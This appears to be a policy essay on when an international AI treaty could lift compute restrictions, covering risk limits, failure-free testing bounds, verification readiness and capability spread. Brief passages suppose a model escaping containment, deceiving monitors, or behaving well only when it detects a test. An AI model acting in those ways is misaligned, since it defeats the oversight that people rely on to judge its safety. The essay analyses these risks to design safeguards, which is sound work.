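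Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk and capability thresholds together. Regulators or companies would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then model how a system could cause harm to find which capabilities would push the risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down. Developers would mostly base their decisions on the resulting capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still so unreliable. In a treaty, inspectors could raise the cap if they found that models at the new size lacked those capabilities or had adequate safeguards. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to choose the level of risk, because that choice means weighing possible harm against benefits and the cost of precautions.

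Developers have made little use of such numbers. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but allowed themselves to define these by capabilities instead of probabilities. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), capability thresholds remain the usual method, although in 2025 Caputo, Murray, Wisakanto and others proposed ways to tie them to quantitative levels of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer zero on quantifying its risk tolerance, because its framework refers to "severe harm" without defining it or giving a probability.

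Many developers instead consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. The NRC does this too, but its baseline is the ordinary accident rate, which nuclear companies barely affect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that AI developers use different baselines. If the baseline is the risk from models already available, it rises with each release. Ten successive models that each added 10 percent to the risk would multiply it by 2.6, even if each increase looked acceptable. A treaty would need to set a fixed baseline when the restrictions begin.

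### How expert estimates compare with the limits

Finke, citing a survey by Grace and colleagues, refers to a "substantial probability" of human extinction if AI development continues without restrictions. Suppose an expert puts the probability at 5 percent over 25 years, or about 0.2 percent a year. This is 20 times HSE's individual limit and more than a billion times the limit on the −1 line. A much more optimistic expert might say 1 in 1,000 over 25 years, or 0.004 percent a year. That would meet the individual limit but be about 30 million times the limit on the −1 line.

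A treaty with one of the stricter limits would therefore probably never lift its restrictions, whichever expert it relied on. With a limit near 1 in 10,000 a year, the choice of expert could determine whether the restrictions are lifted.

A numerical risk estimate may have no basis, even when it comes from a distinguished scientist. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found no such figure in the analysis, in which the physicists argued that the reaction could not spread. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the number up.

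Comparing two estimates from the same experts might cancel some of their errors. Finke's council would estimate the chance of extinction with and without the agreement. As written, Finke's rule ends the agreement if the agreement makes extinction substantially less likely, which is when it is most useful. Finke presumably means the opposite. Even the corrected rule could lift the restrictions when extinction was 30 percent likely with or without the agreement. That might justify abandoning an ineffective agreement, but it would not show that AI was safe.

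### How much testing a limit requires

Testers can put an upper bound on a failure rate even if they never see a failure. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

So after n trials with no failures, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

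| Limit | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials |
| 1 in a million trials | 3 million trials |
| 1 core melt in 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |
| 1.3 × 10^-12 a year | 2.4 trillion years |

Three million short conversations with a chatbot would be easy to run. If each trial were a task that took an AI agent a day, 10,000 agents working in parallel would need 300 days to finish all three million. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 4.7 million trials to reach the same limit. Changing the model or its safeguards should restart the count, since earlier trials tested a different system.

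The formula is also valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three million versions of the same question may provide little more evidence than one trial. Suppose 1 in 1,000 real situations is unlike anything in the tests, and the model fails in 1 in 100 of those. Its real failure rate is then at least 1 in 100,000, ten times a limit of 1 in a million, even if it passed every test. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the bound does not apply to its behavior in real use.

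Kent stresses that a bound on risk is not an estimate of it. A model with no failures in 3,000 trials might be perfectly safe, or it might fail once in 1,000 trials. He suggests asking whether people would still go ahead if the true risk were as high as the bound, but under this test the decision would depend heavily on who has to show that the limit is met.

Physicists had natural evidence for assessing whether the Brookhaven collider could destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays had caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. From this, one team calculated bounds on the chance of destroying the Earth during ten years of operation, ranging from 10^-5 to 2 × 10^-11 depending on the assumptions. Superintelligence has no such natural record, and nobody could build one through repeated trials because a single failure might kill everyone.

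### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers can't test for rare accidents directly either. They estimate how often pumps, valves and other parts fail, then calculate how often those failures would combine to melt the core. The United States has about 5,000 reactor-years of experience with commercial power plants, and one large core melt, at Three Mile Island in 1979. At the benchmark rate, the expected number would be 0.5. One accident is too few to show whether the reactors meet the benchmark, because it is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any rate from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year.

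Worldwide, power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Cores have melted in one reactor at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Five melts give a rate of 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, or 2.5 times the benchmark. Counting Fukushima as one accident lowers this to about 1 in 6,700. Most of these reactors were never subject to American rules, so the comparison doesn't prove American predictions wrong. But Fukushima shows the danger of treating failures as independent, because one tsunami disabled the cooling of all three reactors.

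A treaty could break down the risk from AI in the same way. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that a model tries to escape, a 1 in 1,000 chance that its containment fails, and a 1 in 10 chance that its monitors then fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in a million a year. Testing the containment would take only 3,000 trials without a failure, instead of millions. But a model clever enough to defeat the containment might also know how to deceive the monitors. If it always deceived them, the risk would be ten times higher.

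### Whether an uncertain number is better than none

The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended numerical goals in May 1979, weeks after Three Mile Island. The committee conceded that engineers would often have to rely mainly on judgment, but thought a number would give them a yardstick. In 1987 it added that such guidance would make regulators' and companies' decisions more consistent. Koessler and colleagues argue that choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide afterward that whatever risk remains is acceptable.

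The Brookhaven case supports numerical limits. The team that studied the Moon first reported weaker bounds on the risk, including one of about 1 in 10,000, and wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the claim after Kent objected, but Kent knows of no attempt by the laboratory to seek new approval based on the revised assessment. If the laboratory had already agreed on almost any limit for the risk of an accident that kills billions, nobody could have called that margin comfortable.

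Critics reply that numerical limits create false precision. The NRC's 1986 statement also proposed a limit of one "large release" of radioactive material per million reactor-years, without defining "large". NRC staff worked on a definition for years and found that any version would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to support. In 1993 the NRC let them stop. Diplomats who agreed on a limit for "catastrophic loss of control" could have the same trouble defining that phrase.

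The advisory committee also warned that variable data, poorly understood physics and incomplete analysis would prevent anyone from calculating a reactor's risk precisely. In 1990 the commissioners decided that these uncertainties were too large to use numerical objectives as licensing requirements. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how parts fail, while AI developers have little data on how a new model might cause a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

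These objections rule out raising the cap automatically when an estimate crosses a set threshold, but they are weaker against requiring governments to disclose their estimates. A treaty could require each government to publish its estimate, and the assumptions behind it, before voting on the cap. The estimates would probably be wrong, but a government that put the risk at 1 in 1,000 in the spring would have to explain itself if it voted in the autumn as if the risk were 1 in a million.

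## Readiness of the verification system

Governments that can't agree on how dangerous AI is could still agree to keep the restrictions until they can reliably check each other's compliance. A verification system is easier to test than the safety of a future model, because inspectors can practice on existing chips and data centers. But verification alone doesn't make AI safer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organization RAND, points out that inspectors might prove that a developer stayed below a compute limit without anyone knowing whether the limit prevents the harm. Readiness is therefore better as one of several conditions for lifting restrictions than as the only one.

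### What inspectors would have to check

Suppose a treaty will raise the compute cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, but only for developers who use an approved alignment technique. Before the cap rises, inspectors check that nobody trains a model above 10^24 FLOP, and scientists check that the technique works. Afterward, inspectors check that developers use the technique and stay below the new cap. These are separate tasks, and an organization that is good at counting chips may be unable to judge an alignment technique.

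Governments need working verification before they relax restrictions because they will have to enforce the looser limits. If all large training runs are illegal, inspectors only have to detect one. Once some are legal, a permitted run and a forbidden one may use the same chips for the same number of days and differ only in their code or data. Inspectors then have to find out what a developer is training, preferably without learning its trade secrets. If they can't, a developer could ignore the safety requirement at little risk, and a partial relaxation would in practice remove the requirement.

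Baker and colleagues' framework shows that a conditional permission takes more work to verify than a ban. Inspectors enforcing a ban mainly look for undeclared computing in known or hidden data centers. Under a conditional permission, they must also confirm that developers trained their declared models as they claim, and that the models, data and code have the required properties. Raising the cap tenfold does make forbidden runs easier to detect, since they must be that much larger.

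Better verification can also make the restrictions less burdensome while they last. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant controls on chips because finer control would let people use more chips for safe purposes, with fewer inspections.

### How ready the components are

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that governments could not yet verify rules on computing in data centers, but could after about five years of serious effort. The study deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including efficient training across many small sites and rapid algorithmic progress. It also finds that governments could already verify an agreement to pool resources in a joint AI project, because such projects normally give their members enough information to see how the resources are used.

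Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, one to intercept the data passing between chips and the other to measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. In principle, each layer could verify compliance on its own. But the chip and device layers need substantial further research before rivals could rely on them, and nobody knows how often the human layers would detect a violation.

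Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the most detailed estimates in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They rate a mechanism's feasibility as high if they see no major technical hurdle, and medium if fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing technology within a year. Their time estimates cover both design and installation. They have low confidence in most of these estimates, which assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks. Without that will, the two years since their report have done little to shorten the time remaining.

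The feasibility of a chip registry depends heavily on this assumption. Scher and Thiergart think governments could create a registry in less than a year. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates a similar idea, a compulsory inventory of data center hardware, as having low feasibility because no international body has the power to demand one. Both judgments are reasonable. Listing chips is technically simple, and fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, but someone must have the power to make owners report them.

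Companies have made more progress on locating chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which helps to show where its chips are operating, covers more than 100,000 of them, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI chips to install it, and will inspect some shipments after delivery. However, Scher and Thiergart put the world's stock of high-performance AI chips in the low millions in 2024, so the tool probably covers less than a tenth of them. It also helps the US government enforce its own export controls, and China would hardly accept an American company's software as proof that the United States was obeying a treaty.

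Congress may soon make tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips and report suspected diversions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders cleared the act in early December 2026 for inclusion in the annual defense bill, but Congress had not yet passed that bill.

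The Chip Security Act would set a low standard for a treaty. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version lists on-site audits as only one of several acceptable methods and calls them "periodic", so they need not be unannounced. It also gives the government up to a year to require techniques that are already feasible when the act becomes law, so it would not force anyone to develop better ones.

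Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart would account for chip time. A data center's operator reports its work, inspectors confirm the report, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could repeat part of the declared work in a data center that both governments trust. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that the groups could still run models for users but couldn't efficiently train a large model together.

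Engineers are now building early versions of the verification system. Amodo is preparing a pilot that repeats declared computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with instruments so that a government-funded team can attack its verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which makes its results more useful than a vendor's demonstration. But this account comes from the builders and gives no detection rates, and a few racks are a tiny part of a frontier data center.

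On-chip attestation would let a chip produce cryptographic evidence of what software it is running. It builds on confidential computing, which recent Nvidia chips support and which protects data and code even from the machine's operator. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected each other's code, then ran it on private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks developers and regulators could use this approach at scale today for commercial models. But confidential computing was not designed to resist great powers, and Harack warns against relying on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

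Scher and Thiergart also discuss adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want such hardware to automatically block training runs above a limit, but concede that not all of the mechanisms are ready to deploy.

| Component | What it could show | Estimate by Scher and Thiergart in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
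|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns AI chips, and where they are | High feasibility, under 1 year | No international registry |
| Remote location checks | Whether chips are where their owners say | High, 2 to 4 years | In use on over 100,000 Nvidia chips, for US purposes |
| On-site inspection with perimeter monitoring | Whether the declared chips stay at a site | High, under 2 years | Technically possible, but no treaty grants access |
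| Sensors for classifying workloads | Whether chips are training a model or running one | High, 1 to 3 years | Small pilots |
| Secure execution on the chip | Which code a chip ran | Medium, 1 to 4 years | In commercial use, but not trusted against major powers |
| Added secure processor and enclosure | Whether a chip obeys a range of rules | Medium, 2 to 5 years | Under development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff know of a violation | High, under 1 year | Could start quickly, but detection rate unknown |

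A treaty could therefore begin with registries, inspectors and interviews. These might be enough to police a ban, but allowing a training run based on its content requires the less mature tools in the middle of the table.

### Turning "mature" into a test

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, decides how good its inspections must be using three ideas that could also apply to AI. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might make a bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Timeliness is how soon inspectors should detect that such an amount is missing. Detection probability is the chance that they will detect it.

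For a compute cap, the significant quantity is measured in chip time. At 40 percent utilization, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations in a day, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100-days. A developer could complete it with 1,000 chips in 29 days or with 100 chips in nine and a half months.

| Unmonitored H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
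| 16 | 5 years | 50 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |

Inspectors must detect the run early enough for governments to stop it. If detection takes D days, the response takes R days, and the violator uses N chips, the coalition can stop a run of 10^24 FLOP only if

N × (D + R) < 29,000

If detection and response each take two weeks, inspectors can cover clusters of up to about 1,000 chips. For a cluster of 10,000 chips, detection and response together must take less than three days, so occasional visits are not enough and inspectors need instruments that report continuously. An AI inspectorate could not wait as long as the IAEA, which, according to Krawec, reaches its overall conclusions about each country only about once a year.

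A data center with 10,000 H100s has about 3.65 million chip-days a year. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10^24 FLOP would use only 0.8 percent of them, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the year's chip time to rule one out. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, about 92 percent would be enough.

These figures also become outdated. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a team that needs 1,000 chips for a month today would need only about 110 in two years to get the same result in the same time. A detection goal set in raw FLOP would then miss runs whose results governments had once considered significant. Existing studies also apply less well as significant runs get smaller. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the cap in the draft treaty,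 so verification that works at that scale might still miss a violation of the cap.

### How many exercises are enough

Governments could measure the detection probability by staging mock violations. A test team would run an unauthorized workload at a declared data center, without telling inspectors when or where, and see whether the inspectors detected it in time. The treaty organization would have to approve these runs and delete any models they produced.

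A perfect record in a few exercises proves less than it seems to. The calculation is the same as for a model that passes every trial. If inspectors detect all of n violations, the lowest detection rate p that the record supports at 95 percent confidence is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

If inspectors detect 10 out of 10 violations in a test, the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence bound on their detection rate is about 74 percent. Inspectors who miss a quarter of all violations would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of detecting all 10.

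| Detection rate to be shown | Exercises needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| 74% | 10 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

Requiring detection in all 29 exercises protects well against premature lifting, but it can also keep restrictions in place needlessly. A system that detects 95 percent of violations, better than the 90 percent required, would pass only about 23 percent of the time. Even a system that detects 99 percent would fail one time in four. Allowing one miss in 46 exercises supports the same 90 percent claim, and the 99 percent system would then pass about 92 percent of the time. However, if each exercise simulates a month-long run, 46 in succession would take almost four years, so testers would have to work at several sites at once.

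The test also needs a limit on false alarms, because inspectors could detect every violation by accusing every site. With 1,000 sites and monthly inspections, a false alarm rate of 1 percent would produce 120 wrongful accusations a year. Governments might stop taking even correct accusations seriously. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, inspectors would need about 300 inspections of compliant sites without a false alarm.

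Combining methods could raise the detection rate. If interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence each detected half of all violations independently, together they would detect 87.5 percent. But they probably wouldn't be independent, since all three work badly if only a few loyal people know about a project. The treaty organization should therefore test the whole system instead of multiplying estimates for its parts.

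Exercises at declared sites also don't measure how well inspectors would find a hidden data center. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can reliably find one, and propose tracking chips from the factory instead. By their figures, 1,000 H100s draw about 1.3 megawatts, while roughly 500 data centers worldwide can draw more than 10 megawatts, so a cluster that could break the cap in a month would not stand out by its power use. Governments could test chip tracking separately by checking whether inspectors notice when a known number of chips is missing from the records.

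### Breakout time as the standard

Breakout time is how long a country would need to reach a dangerous capability after deciding to break an agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. People who favor a similar standard for AI argue that inspections are good enough only if other countries would have time to act on what inspectors find. Some want a breakout time of two to three years, so that about one year would remain even if the estimate were badly wrong.

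Breakout time also covers open violations. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods, and a government expels the inspectors and takes over 100,000 H100s in its own data centers. Everyone would know on the first day, but the training run would take only about 290 days. Even with better inspections, the treaty would have to limit each country to about 79,000 H100s to guarantee a full year.

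Scher and colleagues recognize this problem. If governments scrapped the existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would instead keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and rely on inspection and a credible threat of enforcement. Relaxing the restrictions would make breakout faster, since a violator could start with more capable models and perhaps more chips.

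Breakout time is hard to use as a condition for lifting restrictions because the calculation assumes that a dangerous AI needs 10^27 FLOP. Nobody knows the true figure, whereas nuclear physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. If the true figure were 10^26 FLOP, the 290 days would shrink to 29. Rivals who disagreed about how much compute is dangerous would also disagree about the breakout time. Breakout time is more useful for choosing the detection deadline. Negotiators could calculate it under several assumptions, decide how many days they would need to respond, and put the resulting deadline in the treaty. Inspectors could then test themselves against that deadline without having to settle how much compute is dangerous.

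### Who pays for the system

A government that wants to keep the restrictions could refuse to fund verification or to open its data centers for exercises, and then truthfully report that the system isn't ready. Much of the research is vulnerable to this because it still needs funding. Baker and colleagues list money and pilot programs among the open challenges. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a US national laboratory develop verification methods, partly through a defense contract with Nvidia. That could speed up the work, but the US government could then slow it down by cutting one budget.

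The dispute over chip tracking shows how hard it can be to tell whether a technology isn't ready or the industry just doesn't want it. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A treaty organization would need its own engineers to judge such claims.

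Lifting the restrictions anyway would be a poor response to obstruction, because inspectors would still have no working system to use. The treaty could instead penalize stalling. Members could pay into a common fund in proportion to the chips they own, and a government that withheld money or access could lose its veto over the cap or have to shut down some of its chips. Governments could also start paying before any restriction takes effect, as they did for much of the nuclear test ban's monitoring network. There is already some demand for this work. According to Amodo, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

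Developers who want to resume training and companies that sell verification equipment have an incentive to declare the system ready too early. A government that wants to keep the restrictions has the opposite incentive. None of them should design the exercises that test the system. Each government could instead appoint a team to stage mock violations in the other's data centers, since the team would have good reason to make them hard to detect.

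## The spread of capability as a trigger

Governments could base restrictions on how widely AI capability has spread, which would spare them from judging AI's safety or the inspectors' skill. Restricting a technology that everybody already has achieves little, and governments can measure spread by counting models and the countries that made them. But the count depends heavily on what they choose to measure, and they may disagree about whether spread is a reason to loosen or tighten restrictions.

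### Building a model and having one

A treaty could base the trigger on the number of states whose developers have trained a model at a given capability level, or on how far followers trail the leader. It could also use the number of open-weight models at that level, which anyone can download, or each country's share of the world's AI computing power.

Computing power and completed training runs show who can build a model, while open weights let others use one. A country without an AI industry can download a model on the day its developer publishes the weights, though it still couldn't train a successor. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. Access through a company's servers is a weaker form of capability than holding the weights, because the company or its government can end it, as happened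 to foreign users of Mythos 5 in June 2026.

The number of countries that can build a model depends on how much training compute it requires. Epoch AI's data include models above 10^24 FLOP from at least three countries (the United States, China and France), models above 10^25 FLOP from two (the United States and China), and models above 10^26 FLOP only from the United States. The French figure and the Chinese figure at 10^25 FLOP are speculative estimates, and many developers don't publish their training compute.

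Training compute is also a poor guide to capability. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's general capability index than Grok 4, an American model released six months earlier that took an estimated 86 times as much compute. A treaty that used training compute to decide which states to count would have placed Moonshot far behind the developer of Grok 4, even though their models had similar scores.

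### How far behind the followers are

Most researchers measure spread as a lag. If F(s) is the leaders' best score by date s, and f(t) is the followers' best score today, the lag is

L(t) = t − (latest date s at which F(s) ≤ f(t))

Scores jump with each release, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Kimi K2.6's lag was more than eight months measured from GPT-5, five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro, and about seven months by linear interpolation between the two. scaling01 describes these options in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers to fit smooth curves to both series.

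Epoch AI found that open models lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag would be six months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the frontier by four months on narrow tasks and by almost seven on long attacks against simulated networks. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3's lag at the upper end of AISI's range for GLM-5.2.

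Comparisons between countries differ even more. Finke assumes a seven-month American lead over China, which matches the average since 2023 in Epoch AI's data, where the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. But Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. That lead is a difference in score, which can take months to make up even when it is small.

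A working cap would distort a lag measured in time. Once the leaders stop improving, the lag of a follower that stays one point below them grows by a day every day, although the difference in capability hasn't changed. When the follower gains that point, its lag drops to zero. A treaty that froze the frontier should therefore define the gap in scores instead of months.

### April 2026 under one clause

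If a treaty lifted its restrictions once an open-weight model came within six months of the frontier, the choice of benchmarks could determine whether they were lifted. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, and found it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was about two months behind.

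| Measure | Lag in April 2026 | Within six months? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | About 2 months | Yes |
| Epoch AI's index, average for January to May | 4 months | Yes |
| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | 5 months | Yes |
| Epoch AI's index, if the open model must score higher | 6 months | Borderline |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Below a model released 7 months earlier | No |
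| CAISI's benchmarks | About 8 months | No |

A government that wanted to lift the restrictions could have cited the first three rows, and a rival that wanted to keep them could have cited the last two. A clause that required three states to have trained models above 10^26 FLOP would not have been met under any published estimate.

Negotiators could tie the trigger to a specific ability instead of to how far open models lag behind the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5, but Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. It would have met a condition requiring that an open model be able to complete the attack, but not one requiring that open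 models match the frontier.

One success in ten attempts is weak evidence. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3 to 45 percent, so the clause would need to set a minimum success rate and require many more attempts. The simulated network also had no active defenders, which makes the result less informative about well-protected companies.

### Whether spread should loosen or tighten the rules

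People who want to lift restrictions can make two arguments from the spread of capability. If a model is freely available, a rule against building an equally capable one no longer keeps that capability from anyone. And if latecomers have reached the level where incumbents stopped, the restriction no longer preserves the incumbents' lead.

Others would conclude the opposite from the same facts, because the spread of capability lets more people do harm. AISI points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them, and the developer can't recall the model. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

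The stronger argument depends on the purpose of the restriction. If a country withholds chips to stay ahead of a rival, the restriction has failed once the rival makes its own. But if the country fears losing control of superintelligence, a second country's ability to build one doesn't make it any safer, and lifting the cap would let more developers try. The spread of capability below the cap also gives no evidence about whether it is safe to go above it.

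Spread outside the treaty is harder to deal with. If a non-member is about to overtake the members, their restraint may no longer prevent a catastrophe. Finke would allow withdrawal mainly if a previously distant non-member obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit, and recommends four months' notice so that members could stay ahead. Withdrawal might protect their position, but it would also restart the race that the treaty was supposed to stop. By contrast, the list by Scher and colleagues requires strong controls on proliferation before members lift any restrictions.

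A clause has to say whether the spread of capability is grounds for raising the cap or lowering it. One clause could read, "When developers in five member states have each trained a model at the cap, the council votes on raising it." Another could read, "If anyone publishes the weights of a model that completes the reference attack in half of 100 attempts, members lower the cap." A treaty could include both, because the first concerns fairness among members and the second concerns danger from users. If the treaty listed only "the spread of capability" as grounds for review, each government could interpret the phrase to support the change it preferred.

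### Foreign availability in US export law

American export law has long contained a test of this kind. The Export Administration Act of 1979 required the Commerce Department to consider whether a country could obtain a restricted product from outside the United States. Foreign availability existed if the foreign product was comparable in quality and the country could get enough of it to make the American control ineffective.

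The department's regulations define both parts. Officials judge quality by comparing the products' function, technical approach, performance, maintainability and service life. For an adversary country, a sufficient quantity is enough to meet its military needs, so a few smuggled machines are not sufficient.

A positive finding was supposed to end the license requirement, but the president could keep the requirement on national security grounds. In that case, the government had to negotiate with the supplying countries to cut off the foreign source. Amendments in 1985 gave the government six months to do this, which it could extend to eighteen. The law thus let officials first try to reverse the spread, then lift the control if they failed.

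The test led to decontrol only occasionally. In 1989 the department used it to lift controls on sales to the Soviet bloc of desktop computers in the class of IBM's PC AT, over the Defense Department's objections. In 2015 it found that China could get comparable plasma etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon, from a non-American source, and the United States dropped its export control on the American machines. In 2023 the United States restricted more advanced etching machines.

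The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 replaced most of the 1979 law. It states that unilateral controls on widely available products are generally less effective, and it requires officials to consider foreign development when they choose which emerging technologies to restrict. Availability is therefore a factor in their decisions, but they no longer have the duty, imposed by the 1979 law, to lift a control after finding that a product is available abroad.

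The quantity test would be almost meaningless for AI models because anyone can copy published weights at practically no cost. One release therefore supplies every country, although users still need chips to run the model. Nearly the whole dispute would be about comparable quality, and the measures of that for April 2026 range from two to eight months behind.

### Computer thresholds in the 1990s

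For computers, presidents mostly bypassed the formal test and raised the thresholds themselves. The government measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and sorted countries into groups. The table shows the speed above which civilian buyers in a group that included China, Russia and India needed a license.

| Announced | Threshold for civilian buyers, in MTOPS |
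|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 27-fold in a little over six years, and most of the increase came after 1999. Ordinary products had begun to exceed the limits. In 1999, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop computer as powerful enough for the government to restrict.

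Officials relied more on whether the United States could still control its own products than on what foreign companies made. A Stanford study behind the 1995 decision argued that computers can't be controlled when they are small, cheap, numerous and easy to upgrade. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, objected in 1998 that the study lacked evidence for this, and that nobody had properly analyzed what hostile countries could do with faster machines.

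The auditors' objection applies equally to AI. Showing that a limit no longer works does not show whether the restricted technology is dangerous. Raising an unenforceable limit may still be sensible, since inspectors could spend their effort on larger machines instead. But a treaty that raised its compute cap whenever ordinary chips made the old one easy to exceed would eventually permit the systems it was meant to prevent. Better algorithms already increase the effective compute available under a fixed cap, and raising the cap would increase it further.

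The unit also became outdated, so in 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure better suited to modern processors. Exporters then had to learn a new threshold in the new unit.

### Who can move the measure

Leading laboratories can make the gap between them and their competitors look smaller by withholding their best models. Epoch AI's index covers only models with enough public results, and Epoch AI warns that laboratories hold some models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. OpenAI's canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, would not count toward the public frontier. A company that wanted restrictions lifted because capabilities had spread could keep its newest model private and cite how close competitors were to its public models.

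Developers behind the frontier can also withhold models. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A count of downloadable models would not have included it in August 2026, but by October it was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. If the spread of capability led to tighter rules, developers would have more reason to withhold models.

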